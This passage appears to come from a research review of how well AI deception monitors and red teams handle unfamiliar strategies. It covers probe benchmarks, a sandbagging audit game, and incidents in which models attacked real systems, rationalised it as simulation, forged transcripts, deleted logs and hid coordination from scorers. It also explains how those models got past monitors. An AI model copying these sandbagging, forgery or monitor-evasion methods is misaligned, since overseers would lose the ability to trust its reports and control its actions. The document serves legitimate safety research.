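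When the training and test cases came from the same six datasets, training raised the ranking score from 0.783 to 0.997. In a separate experiment, the researchers left out one dataset at a time, trained on the other five and tested on the missing one. Training then raised the average score only from 0.859 to 0.895. The two experiments used different test cases, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a developer who saw only the near-perfect score would have greatly overestimated how much training helps on new datasets.

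Quan and colleagues explain that a monitor tested on a random split can exploit recurring task templates, formatting and labelling habits that may not recur in a new dataset. Training improved the score on five of the six datasets left out of training but lowered it on the other from 0.869 to 0.729. The monitor also made some of its mistakes with much higher confidence, which is a problem if reviewers look only at its highest-confidence cases. Training on free-form answers didn't help at all with multiple-choice ones, or vice versa.

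Monitors not trained for the task also do worse on some datasets. The best general-purpose model in the study reached 0.962 overall, but the four strongest models with complete results were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on the two datasets of long transcripts of agents using tools. Those datasets are probably the closest to what developers need to monitor. They differ from the rest in several ways, so transcript length may not explain the drop.

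### Training on known misbehaviour

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, January 2026) separates kinds of misbehaviour more deliberately. The benchmark has 3,010 test cases and pairs each bad response with a harmless response to the same request. It covers safety and permission violations (such as insecure code), sycophancy and bias, and specification gaming, which means exploiting loopholes in how a task is set or scored. The researchers consider specification gaming the hardest to collect and detect, because it is hard to predict which loopholes a model will find.

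In one experiment, researchers tested whether training a monitor on misbehaviour that is easy to collect would help it catch less obvious kinds. Before training, the monitor, a small open-weight model, missed 59% of safety violations in code. After training on such violations, it missed none and raised false alarms on only 3% of harmless cases. However, it missed 86% of cases of specification gaming in code.

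The monitor trained on sycophancy flagged nearly everything, with false alarm rates from 64% to 93%, so its low miss rates on almost every kind of misbehaviour don't show that its training carried over better. Even if it missed nothing, a monitor with a 64% false alarm rate would have a balanced accuracy of only 0.68.

Training on the full set of 153,581 examples reduced false alarms overall and helped with safety violations, but the monitor missed 70% of unseen specification gaming, up from 49% before any training. A model twice the size showed the same pattern.

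These results apply most directly to small monitors trained on a narrow set of cases. Many developers instead write instructions for a large general-purpose model, and some of those models missed far fewer cases in the benchmark, though they raised moderately more false alarms. These monitors can still overfit to known cases, because developers use those cases to revise the instructions and choose the threshold. Yang and colleagues didn't test how well this tuning carries over to unfamiliar strategies.

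### Lies of a new kind

The newest test to hold out whole families of lies dates from November 2026. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained probes on four open-weight models that had lied about simple facts when instructed to, then tried the probes on three other kinds of lie: a model denying that it knows the answer to a question from a user with harmful intentions, choosing a different multiple-choice answer from the one it gives in neutral conditions, and making false claims about itself.

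With all the data and access available, the probes' ranking score averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on the new kinds. On the multiple-choice lies, the probes for two of the models did no better than chance.

Training on more data of the familiar kind widened the gap between scores on familiar and new kinds of lies. As the training set grew from 100 to 3,000 transcripts, the score on familiar lies kept rising. The score on new kinds held steady up to about 560 transcripts, then fell for most probes that read the model's internal activity. The fall was small, around 0.02 on average, but a developer who watched only the familiar score would see no reason to stop adding data. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes were learning details specific to one kind of lie, including traces of the instruction to tell it. On one model, the gap was smallest for the model's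 false claims about itself, where the prompt could also tell it to lie.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) found evidence that such failures can occur even when a model's internal activity contains signs of the new lies. Probes trained on other data averaged 0.41 to 0.48, depending on their design, on four unfamiliar kinds of lie. New probes trained on examples of each kind averaged 0.93. So the original training examples hadn't taught the probes to find information that was there. The comparison isn't exact, because the new probes read the model's activity during a follow-up question.

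Most of the original probes scored below 0.2 when models denied having dangerous knowledge, so they consistently rated the lies as more honest than the truth. Reversing such a probe would make it a good detector, but a developer would need labelled examples to know that it needed reversing.

Broader training is an obvious remedy, and some evidence suggests it could help. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on true and false statements of five types: definitions, everyday facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the others, but almost failed on lies told to agree with a user, with a ranking score of about 0.55. It did no better when a prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that telling the truth went against what the user expected. A single probe trained on every kind of case did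 well on all of them. The cases apparently share a common signal, but the researchers needed examples of the difficult lies to find it.

Ying and colleagues could also predict almost perfectly how well a probe would carry over. A linear probe works by measuring activity along one direction, which can be written as a list of weights. If *a* is the direction for familiar lies and *b* the direction for new ones, the researchers measured how well the two align as

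*a*ᵀΣ*b* / √(*a*ᵀΣ*a* × *b*ᵀΣ*b*),

where Σ describes how the model's activity varies across the test cases. The formula gives little weight to differences between the probes in places where the activity barely changes. Across pairs of datasets, this number accounted for 98% of the variation in ranking scores. Unfortunately, *b* comes from a probe trained on the new lies, so a developer can't calculate it for a kind of lie that nobody has collected.

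A developer who knows which kind of deception to expect can build a monitor for it. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) wrote training prompts for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing and forgery, along with some general prompts. The best single probe averaged 0.721 across ten test sets. When the researchers chose the best specialised probe for each set after seeing the results, the average rose to 0.797. Probes trained directly on cases from a test set were close to perfect on nine of the ten sets.

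Natarajan and colleagues recommend that developers decide which kinds of deception worry them most and use probes matched to those kinds. This is sensible for a known threat. In a further test where the researchers knew the kind of deception beforehand, the matched probe beat a generic one for 12 of the 16 kinds. But developers can't match a probe to a strategy that no one has thought of.

### Taking away the instruction to deceive

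Detection results are better when the kinds of deception stay the same and only the setting changes. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave a Llama model scenarios containing a fact and a question about it. In some, the prompt told the model to be honest, to make something up or to leave something out. In others, the prompt gave the model an incentive to deceive but no instruction, and Luikham calls deception in these scenarios spontaneous.

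Probes trained on spontaneous deception reached a balanced accuracy of 0.98 on instructed deception. The best result for probes trained on instructed deception and tested on spontaneous deception was 0.89, only slightly below the 0.93 for probes trained and tested on spontaneous deception. The directions that separated deceptive from honest answers were also much more similar in the two settings than chance would predict.

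The probes did much worse at distinguishing kinds of deception. After training on instructed cases, they correctly labelled only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions, though they recognised over 99% of honest answers. Probes trained on spontaneous cases correctly labelled at least 92% of each kind in the instructed setting. A developer who can collect spontaneous cases therefore has good reason to train on them. Luikham suggests that spontaneous cases may leave subtler traces, or that their imperfect labels kept the probes from relying on features of one setting.

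This test covered only one model, in scenarios that another model wrote and whose realism nobody confirmed. A third model judged which spontaneous answers were deceptive, and it agreed with a human on 82% to 85% of a checked sample. The scenarios also supplied a motive to deceive, so the deception was spontaneous only in that nobody asked for it. Cooney and colleagues saw larger drops in detection performance when they moved from instructed lies to trained ones. Still, Luikham's result suggests that a probe can work when nobody has told the model to lie, if the model is still deceiving in a familiar way.

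### The sandbagging game

A good auditor can combine several tools and notice when one is misleading, so tests of a single probe or monitor may underestimate what an auditor can detect. The UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game, published with FAR.AI and Anthropic in December 2025, gave a blue team a wide choice of tools and five models of unknown origin.

The red team had trained two of the five models to underperform on certain tests unless a secret condition was met, which let it prove that those models still had the ability they were hiding. The other three models were benign. The blue team had to estimate the probability that each model was sandbagging and say on which tests. To win, it had to assign at least 90% to each sandbagging model and no more than 50% to each benign one. A referee also had to rate the evidence for each accusation as at least reasonably clear, a score of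 4 out of 7.

In a practice game with simpler models, the blue team spent 40 person-hours and caught one of two sandbagging models by reading transcripts, became moderately suspicious of the other, and cleared three benign ones. For the real game, the red team trained its sandbagging models to make the sort of mistakes a weaker model makes. It also gave some models harmless quirks that might look suspicious.

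The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. It classified one of the five models correctly. It then had another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, and it finished with two correct. Taylor and colleagues didn't tell the team its first result before the second stage.

| Model | What it was | Confidence in sandbagging, stage one | Stage two |
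|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, a weak model made to look larger | 95% | 95% |

After the first stage, the blue team was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its confidence, because an accusation could succeed only if the team reported at least 90% confidence in it. That may explain why the team reported such high confidence in its wrong accusations, but not why it accused the wrong models. The team expected Yew to do well because it was a large model, so it took Yew's ordinary mistakes as deliberate when Yew was in fact weak.

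The probes were arguably the best method in the first stage. They were trained on simple statements made under instructions to be honest or dishonest, none of which involved sandbagging, yet they gave Cedar high scores on many tests. Detection had carried over to an unfamiliar strategy, but the blue team didn't trust the result enough to act on it.

The blue team had some reason for doubt. Baobab and Oak both overused double negatives and repeated the options in multiple-choice questions, and these harmless habits set off the probes. The team noticed this but had no clean way to correct for it. Maple's scores looked high as well, because the team had compared them with too narrow a sample of ordinary conversations. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) reports similar trouble with probes that flagged 99% of examples from harmless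 retrained models and carried over to only one of five held-out training runs.

A monitor can wrongly flag unfamiliar honest behavior as well as miss unfamiliar deception. A test that tries the monitor on new kinds of deception but reuses the old honest cases will underestimate its false alarm rate.

### One correct demonstration

In the second stage, the blue team's most useful method was to train a model on a stronger model's correct solution to one test question and see how much the trained model's score on that test rose. A single demonstration shouldn't help much if the model lacks the ability, but it might bring out an ability the model is hiding. Cedar's scores jumped, and the team became almost certain that it was sandbagging.

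The method would probably have exposed Oak too. When Taylor and colleagues tried it after the game, Oak's score on the hacking challenges rose by about 35 percentage points. During the game, the blue team ran out of time to set up training on those challenges, so it trained Oak on other tests instead. It saw no improvement at hacking and wrongly became less suspicious of Oak. The same approach had worked for Cedar, whose scores rose even on tests it wasn't trained on. Cedar sandbagged broadly and Oak on only one kind of task, so whether the method carried over to other tests depended on how selectively the model sandbagged.

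Benign models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 percentage points on a set of hard science questions, which kept the blue team suspicious of it. A reference model that the team knew to be benign gained as much on a reasoning test. The training restored full performance in both sandbagging models, but the gains didn't reliably distinguish them from benign models.

Training a model to stop sandbagging may be enough for a developer who only wants to measure its ability. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* argues that detection still matters, because a model that sandbags might be deceptive in other ways. This training also requires correct demonstrations, which are hard to produce for open-ended work such as research, and access that outside testers often don't have.

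Real sandbagging could be easier to catch than Cedar's or Oak's. The red team trained the underperformance in directly, so the models didn't have to reason about when or how to do it. A model that decided to sandbag by itself might need to reason about both, and a monitor could read that reasoning. Probes might also do better on such a model, since the models in the game may have learned little more than a reflex to underperform.

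Real sandbagging could be harder to deal with in other ways. A model with its own reasons for hiding an ability might resist attempts to bring it out, or perform well whenever it thought it was in training and sandbag elsewhere. Taylor and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that one demonstration would work as well on such a model. They also tested only tasks with clear right answers, and sandbagging may be harder to spot in open-ended work.

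The game is too small to give a detection rate because it involved only ten models, counting those in the practice game, and one blue team. Two of the team's five verdicts were correct, which shows that a capable team with good tools can fail, but not that auditors would be right 40% of the time.

### How many cases will be unfamiliar

A monitor's overall catch rate also depends on the share of its cases that are unfamiliar. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of familiar cases and 50% of unfamiliar ones. If a tenth of its cases are unfamiliar, it catches 86% overall (0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50%). If four fifths are unfamiliar, it catches 58%. No test measures that share, because the people who build a test choose its mix of cases.

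The share of unfamiliar cases also affects whether more training would help. Suppose further training on familiar cases raised the detection rate for them from 90% to 99% but lowered the rate for unfamiliar cases from 50% to 40%, a larger version of the trade-off that Goyal and colleagues found. The monitor would catch more cases overall only if fewer than about 47% of them were unfamiliar (9 ÷ 19).

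A developer can raise the share of unfamiliar cases by making a model safer. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of familiar cases and 50% of unfamiliar ones, and a model produces 90 familiar cases and 10 unfamiliar ones. If the developer trains away 80 of the familiar cases, half of the remaining 20 are unfamiliar. The monitor's overall catch rate falls from 86% to 70%, but the number of missed cases also falls, from 14 to 6. An earlier test would overstate the monitor's current catch rate, even though the model now does less harm.

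Records of flagged cases from real use can't show by themselves whether detection carries over to unfamiliar strategies. If four fifths of misreporting cases use unfamiliar strategies, and the monitor catches 5% of those and 90% of the rest, about 82% of the cases it catches will still be familiar. A developer reading the records could easily conclude that unfamiliar strategies were rare.

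## Whether red teams foresee what models actually do

Developers sometimes discover serious misbehaviour only when they search their records afterwards. Comparing what the model did with what its testers had prepared for is the most direct check on a red team's foresight. In two such cases in the summer of 2026, Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI found that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

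### Claude Mythos 5 and the Python package

The most serious of Anthropic's cases involved Claude Mythos 5. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open, and the model soon reached it.

The model read that someone at the fictional company would regularly install a certain Python package. Nobody had registered that package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, so the model set out to publish malicious code there under the same name. It spent most of the run trying to open a PyPI account. At one point it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which it needed to register an email address. It eventually found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked and published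 the package. Fifteen outside machines installed it, apparently all belonging to security firms that scan new software. One firm's machine leaked access credentials, which the model used to enter the firm's live database.

Throughout the run, the model described the internet as a simulation in its chain of thought. When PyPI's sign-up page looked real, the model wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack and not okay, but then wrote that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. When the security firms' scanners installed the package, the model treated the scanners as part of the exercise.

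Anthropic at first took this reasoning at face value. Its July report said the models had apparently attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of the simulation. In September the company said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

### Evidence that the reasoning was biased

Anthropic changed its mind after a series of experiments on the transcript. In one, it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that judgment in its reasoning for only 1% of its actions. It had described the results as part of the simulation for 72%, and had not addressed whether the system was real for the rest. The model could evidently recognise a real system, but it rarely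 did so during the task.

Anthropic also edited the transcript just before the model committed to its plan, then re-ran the model from that point. The edits added details, such as genuine-looking certificates, that made the internet seem more real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in 88% of re-runs, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in about 45%, much the same as before. If its stated belief had been driving its actions, they should have changed too.

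The model gave up its original route to PyPI only when the researchers inserted an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of re-runs.

The researchers also interrupted the transcript at many points to ask whether the model's actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged this in up to 88% of answers soon after it committed to the plan, but in almost none by the time it published the package. It was about twice as likely to admit possible harm (27% against 13%) when the researchers described its answer as a private note.

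None of this proves that the model was lying, and Anthropic found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of being misleading. Tools for reading its internal activity gave weak hints of unspoken doubts, but some of their output can be made up. Anthropic calls the behaviour biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Smith and colleagues' labelling problem therefore applies to real incidents too, because everyone can now agree that the model's account of its situation was false without agreeing on how sincere it was.

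### Which monitors would have caught it

Anthropic later ran several monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript and two others. One came from an unreleased research model that attacked outside systems after its target shut down. The other came from Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company whose name was nearly the same as the fictional company's.

| Model | How its reasoning described the real systems | Actions that auto mode would have blocked | Result from the offline monitor |
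|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | A simulated internet | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions; would probably have missed the incident |
| Research model | A replica of the internet, with targets meant for other contestants | 7% | Would have caught the incident |
| Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |

Auto mode is a safeguard in Anthropic's coding tool that checks each action before the model carries it out. The offline monitor reads transcripts afterwards. Anthropic designed it mainly to detect catastrophic sabotage, but also unusually reckless actions.

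The offline monitor failed on Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led it to classify the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the model's actions and their results, the flag rate rose from about 1% to about 50%.

Reading a model's reasoning can still help a monitor. The offline monitor caught the research model largely because that model identified the harm it had caused and described it in its reasoning. Anthropic thinks the monitor would probably have missed the incident otherwise. A developer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate any flag from either version, but this would add false alarms.

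Other monitors did better. Blocking monitors that Anthropic had recently built to stop models from escaping their test environments caught the behaviour reliably. The classifiers that stop customers from using Claude for hacking would have blocked all three incidents, but also the exercises themselves. The instructions alone triggered them, and when Anthropic gave them only the models' actions, they flagged many that came before the model had reached the internet. Anthropic doesn't use these classifiers in cybersecurity tests because they flag so much. Their success here is therefore weak evidence that they can distinguish a model that misdescribes its situation from one that is doing the exercise.

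Auto mode and the offline monitor failed on different incidents. Auto mode would have blocked most of Mythos 5's actions, and the offline monitor would have caught the research model, so together they would have covered all three cases. Layering monitors can help when they miss different incidents, but Anthropic gave no false alarm rates for comparable runs without misbehavior.

### A known kind of failure in an unfamiliar form

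Anthropic wrote that its pre-release testing "did not anticipate" the incidents, but also that the incidents did not represent "a new kind of misalignment". Both statements can be true because they describe the failure at different levels of detail.

Anthropic already knew that its models sometimes rationalised bad behaviour and took reckless actions to finish a task. Claude Fable 5, for example, had justified fixing prices in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical. But Anthropic had never tested its models in a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no intended solution within its permitted scope.

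A monitor has to recognise the specific form that misbehaviour takes in a transcript, including the reasons the model gives for its actions. The offline monitor's designers had the right category in mind, reckless behaviour, but the monitor missed a case where the model's reasoning made recklessness look like part of an authorised simulation. Griffin and colleagues know of no published attack policy that had produced this form of reasoning.

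This makes it harder to say how much misreporting is unfamiliar, because the answer depends on how broadly incidents are categorized. The incident is a new example of a known strategy if the category is "a model rationalizes ignoring a limit", but it may be a kind nobody had tested if the category is "a model describes real systems as simulated, and this persuades the monitor". A developer who uses broad categories will find few surprises, but the monitor may still miss cases within them.

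Even the unfamiliar form had some precedent in Anthropic's own records. A later search of Mythos 5's training found that in about one episode in 4,000, the model had justified reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour by saying, correctly, that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely, so it did not ask what would happen if a model made the same argument about a real system.

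Once Anthropic knew what to look for, the behaviour was easy to produce. It built misconfigured exercises on a simulated internet, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package, in 82% of 150 runs. That rate is probably higher than an ordinary test would give, because an automated auditor was trying to draw out bad behaviour. Still, a red team could have found the problem by putting the model in the right situation, without inventing a subtle deception.

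The replica's internet really is simulated, so a model that says so is telling the truth, and this flaw is hard to remove. In every run with severe harm, the model's reasoning treated either the whole environment or the people in it as fake. The replica can test whether a model acts recklessly when it thinks it is in a simulation, but it can't fully reproduce the misreporting in the original incident.

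### Falsified records in the OpenAI incident

The OpenAI incident involved much more deliberate misreporting. Two members of METR's staff and Redwood Research's chief scientist investigated it at OpenAI's offices. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated through an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how an automated scorer would judge their work.

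Many of the agents had hacking tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They worked out how to calculate the correct answers without hacking, but they thought the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained this way, so they looked for ways to falsify the transcripts. The investigators believe OpenAI had not set up such a check.

The agents eventually replaced part of the system that ran their commands, so a transcript could show one command while the system ran another. In one test, the transcript showed a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of such forgeries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined.

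All the forgeries they found were small, obvious experiments. They found no case where an agent used the method to hide a larger operation, although they warn that a skilful forgery would be harder to spot. Some agents also tried to delete their logs, apparently without success during the period investigated. Outside OpenAI, agents labelled malicious changes on Hugging Face with innocent-sounding terms such as "isolated diagnostics".

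The agents often wrote in their chains of thought that they wanted to fool the scorer. Reasoning about deceiving people was rare and weak. The forgeries come closer to strategic deception than anything in the Mythos 5 transcript, because the agents planned to create a false impression to get a better score. But their target was an automated scorer, and they made no apparent effort to hide the plan from anyone who could read their reasoning.

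OpenAI created its evaluation of whether models would compromise infrastructure in these exercises only after the incident, and it describes no earlier test of whether models would forge their own records. Its later review of training runs found that models had sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their message logs to hide cheating. OpenAI recognised these precedents only in hindsight, as Anthropic had with its own.

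Control evaluations would not usually cover forged records either. Griffin and colleagues describe a METR framework that separates whether agents can break a monitor from whether they can hide an attack from a working one. Control evaluations address the second, and generally assume that the monitor receives an accurate record. An agent that can change the record may get past a monitor that would easily have recognised the real actions. METR has since argued that developers should protect the tools they use to observe agents as security-critical infrastructure.

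It is unclear which records the forgeries altered. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately read, but Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. The two accounts may refer to different logs or different attempts.

OpenAI tested its monitors after the incident, with encouraging results. A system that reviews agents' actions in its coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested. OpenAI also says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

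An alert doesn't guarantee the right response, though. In late June, OpenAI's staff investigated an alert and found that agents in an earlier run of the same evaluation were using the message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. The people responsible for incident response did not yet understand how significant the agents' communication was.

### How much these incidents can prove

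There are few incidents to learn from, and many are related. Anthropic's four cases came from seven runs, all in exercises built by the same partner. OpenAI's agents shared their forgery methods, so the 96 transcripts with forged records are not independent discoveries. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across major AI companies, but they aren't a representative sample of misbehaviour.

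Researchers may also have missed some incidents. Anthropic identified its first three cases by reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs. It found the fourth in August, while gathering material for METR, in a set of transcripts that the review had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access. This search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

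This is fairly reassuring about incidents that resemble the known ones. But an AI reviewer can be misled by the transcript it is reading, as Anthropic's offline monitor was. Wijk and colleagues found a similar problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They relied heavily on it to analyse the OpenAI transcripts, and it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing.

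No one has shown that any of these incidents was a plan to deceive human overseers. Anthropic found no attempts to evade oversight in its cases, and OpenAI's agents mostly tried to fool a scorer. So the incidents can't show whether red teams would foresee what a scheming model might do. Red teams might be better prepared for a scheming model, since that is the adversary they usually imagine.

### Testing monitors on past incidents

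Running a monitor on past incidents (often called back-testing) avoids some of the problems with invented attacks. Nobody instructed the model to misbehave, so no hidden attack prompt left traces in its writing. The test also includes behaviour that the red team hadn't thought of. In the Mythos 5 case, back-testing preserves a false claim about a real system, which a simulated replica can't do.

Back-testing works best for exposing particular weaknesses. One incident was enough to show that biased reasoning could mislead Anthropic's offline monitor, but showing that a monitor is reliable takes many more. A monitor that misses 63% of incidents would still catch three independent incidents in a row about one time in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). A monitor that misses nearly 10% would have about the same chance of catching 30 in a row. These calculations assume that known incidents are a random sample,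 but the ones nobody noticed are probably harder to catch.

An incident also loses some of its value as a test once developers have used it to improve a monitor. Anthropic is now running an extra classifier with instructions aimed at incidents like these. If that classifier catches the Mythos 5 transcript, this will confirm that it handles the known case, but will be much weaker evidence that it can catch the next incident.

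New models may fail in new ways, too. In 87% of its reasoning passages, the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's fourth case treated the systems it was attacking as part of the exercise, though it never described its surroundings as simulated. Mythos 5 later gave a different justification in the same partner's test environment. A monitor tuned on the first case might have caught the second, but nobody could have assumed that it would.

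Anthropic had Claude Opus 5, released after Mythos 5, choose the next step at critical points in the transcripts of two earlier incidents. It always declined to continue the Mythos 5 attack, but almost never declined to continue the research model's. Each test covered a single step in a history that another model had written, so the results are weak evidence of what Opus 5 would do from the start. They do suggest that fixing the behaviour in one incident may not fix it in another.

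Griffin and colleagues point out that an earlier model's behaviour is still only a substitute for a new model's. A developer could collect fresh examples by first running the new model in a more secure setting, but the model might behave differently there than in ordinary use.

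## Whether the range of strategies can be widened and its gaps estimated

A red team can learn from past incidents about strategies it failed to imagine, but only after a model has used them. To prepare for misreporting that hasn't happened yet, the team has to think of a wider range of strategies, or at least estimate how much it is leaving out.

### The limit of human imagination

A red team trying to get past a monitor is likely to use strategies that are well known in the field. If it makes enough attempts, it will probably also find more obscure ones. But it won't try a strategy that nobody on the team can conceive of, however many attempts it makes. Recruiting people with different backgrounds widens the range of strategies somewhat, but a model may have options that wouldn't occur to any person.

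Lists of threats have the same weakness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers eight pathways by which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of future models. One of its main claims is that this threat modelling is sufficient. A commentary, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), calls the argument for that claim unsatisfying because it amounts to Anthropic having tried its best to think of pathways. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that handling eight listed threats means little unless they were a held-out test set, because otherwise they aren't representative of the threats that come as a surprise.

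80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) quotes METR's finding that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks, often in elaborate ways that METR believed humans would not consider. Some of the tricks are easy enough to imagine in hindsight. For example, one agent told to speed up a program instead disabled the test's timer, so that the program seemed to run impossibly fast.

Models could be as inventive about deceiving their overseers, though this is an inference and not a very secure one. An agent that cheats on a test can often check whether a trick works, whereas a model trying to deceive its overseers may get no feedback until they catch it. Still, METR's finding makes it harder to assume that a model can't think of a strategy that a group of experts missed.

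### Letting models devise the strategies

One way to widen the range of strategies is to have models devise them. Daniels, Moodley and colleagues (2026) report in *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits with Prompt-Level Strategic Deception* that an automated red team lowered the success rate of every auditing method they tried it on, usually while leaving the auditor as confident as before.

Models were much less impressive when they had to judge and carry out covert plans without that kind of help. The main evidence is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have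 made it robust against a determined effort to find and shut it down.

METR could also compare models with a human expert, the researcher who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring. The researcher compiled 16 attack strategies that were effective against the monitoring and 16 that weren't. Anthropic's best internal models scored near chance at telling them apart, according to 80,000 Hours. With only 32 strategies, a model that guessed would get between 11 and 21 right about 95% of the time, so the test could have missed a slight ability, but not one close to the expert's. When models tried to carry out covert plans, they also made obvious mistakes, such as giving incoherent justifications.

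Besides having better judgement, the expert researcher could plan in private. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the researcher disabled or fooled monitors with modest effort, but monitors that also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught this almost immediately. A model that has to reason in writing lacks that privacy, so METR expected disabling or fooling the monitors to be very hard for the models of the time.

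Later assessments mostly agree. In its August report, which covers events up to mid-July, Anthropic judged that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight intentionally, but it listed the possibility that this was wrong as a limitation. In October, Rein (2026) wrote in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that current AIs still seemed relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, because recent incidents had left a lot of evidence. But Rein's list would not have included an incident that left no evidence. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes evaded its production monitors when told to, which suggests that the gap is narrowing. METR itself expected models to get substantially better at sustaining rogue deployments within months.

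A model can be useful on a red team well before it is capable of dangerous scheming, because poor judgement matters less there than in a real attack. METR found that agents did much worse on tasks where they couldn't make many small attempts and learn quickly from each one. A deployed model trying to deceive its overseers faces that limit, but a red team can test every proposal against the monitor and keep whatever works. Even if only 2% of a model's proposals were good, 200 proposals would contain about four good ones, and the red team could identify them from the monitor's scores.

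### Doubts about machine-made strategies

A thousand copies of one model may all propose much the same strategy. 80,000 Hours reports that models often tried the same ineffective way of hiding information from monitors, and Anthropic's auditing agent often failed because it fixated on an early idea. These anecdotes don't measure how varied models' ideas are, but they make it unwise to assume that many attempts will produce many strategies.

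Clustering is less of a problem if the red team uses the model that the developer is worried about, or a close relative. The developer needs to find only the strategies this model would use, and the habits that narrow its ideas on the red team may also narrow them in deployment. The match won't be perfect, because a model asked to beat a monitor may think of different strategies from a model that drifts into deception while trying to finish a task.

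Human prompts can also steer a model back towards human ideas. Daniels and colleagues gave their red-team model a general strategy written by people, and the model worked out how to implement it. The model's success is better evidence that it can develop human ideas than that it can find new ones.

A developer could instead state only the goal and leave the strategy open, or collect strategies that models reach without anyone asking them to deceive. For example, the Kimi model learned to obey mainly when monitored, and OpenAI's agents experimented with forging their transcripts. Such strategies are closer to what models do by themselves, but the collection will still lack any that nobody noticed.

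A model with hidden aims might also offer the red team its weaker ideas and withhold the best ones. Even a well-meaning model might hold back. Business Standard's account of Anthropic's report gives reluctance to behave dishonestly as one reason a model might underperform on an assessment.

Selective withholding would have been difficult for the models that METR tested, because a model that can't tell effective strategies from ineffective ones can't hold back only the effective ones. It could refuse to contribute anything useful, but a red team that also used other models would probably notice that its contributions were worse. This argument will weaken as models get better at judging strategies. It also assumes that the models weren't sandbagging on METR's test.

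The most sensible red team therefore seems to be a mix of people, the model in question and models from other developers, with some of them working without suggested strategies. This mix should produce a wider range of strategies than people alone. It will still leave gaps, and the developer will want to know how large they are.

### What a clean sweep proves

Suppose a red team tests a monitor on *k* strategy families and the monitor catches them all. For simplicity, count each family as either caught or missed, and let *m* be the share of new families that the monitor would miss. If the *k* families are independent draws from the same source as the new ones, the chance of a clean sweep is (1 − *m*)^*k*. The 95% upper bound on *m* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

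*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*).

| Families tested, all caught | Upper bound on the share of new families missed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | Just under 5% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |

The audit that caught all three saboteur models belongs in the top row at best, because those models were variants of one type. A tool that found all 14 of *AuditBench*'s behaviours could still miss up to 19% of new ones.

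The bound shows how high the miss rate could plausibly be. A best guess would be lower: someone who began by treating every miss rate as equally likely would expect a rate of 20% after three catches (1 ÷ (3 + 2)). But a developer who wants to rule out a bad monitor has to consider the much higher rates that three catches leave possible.

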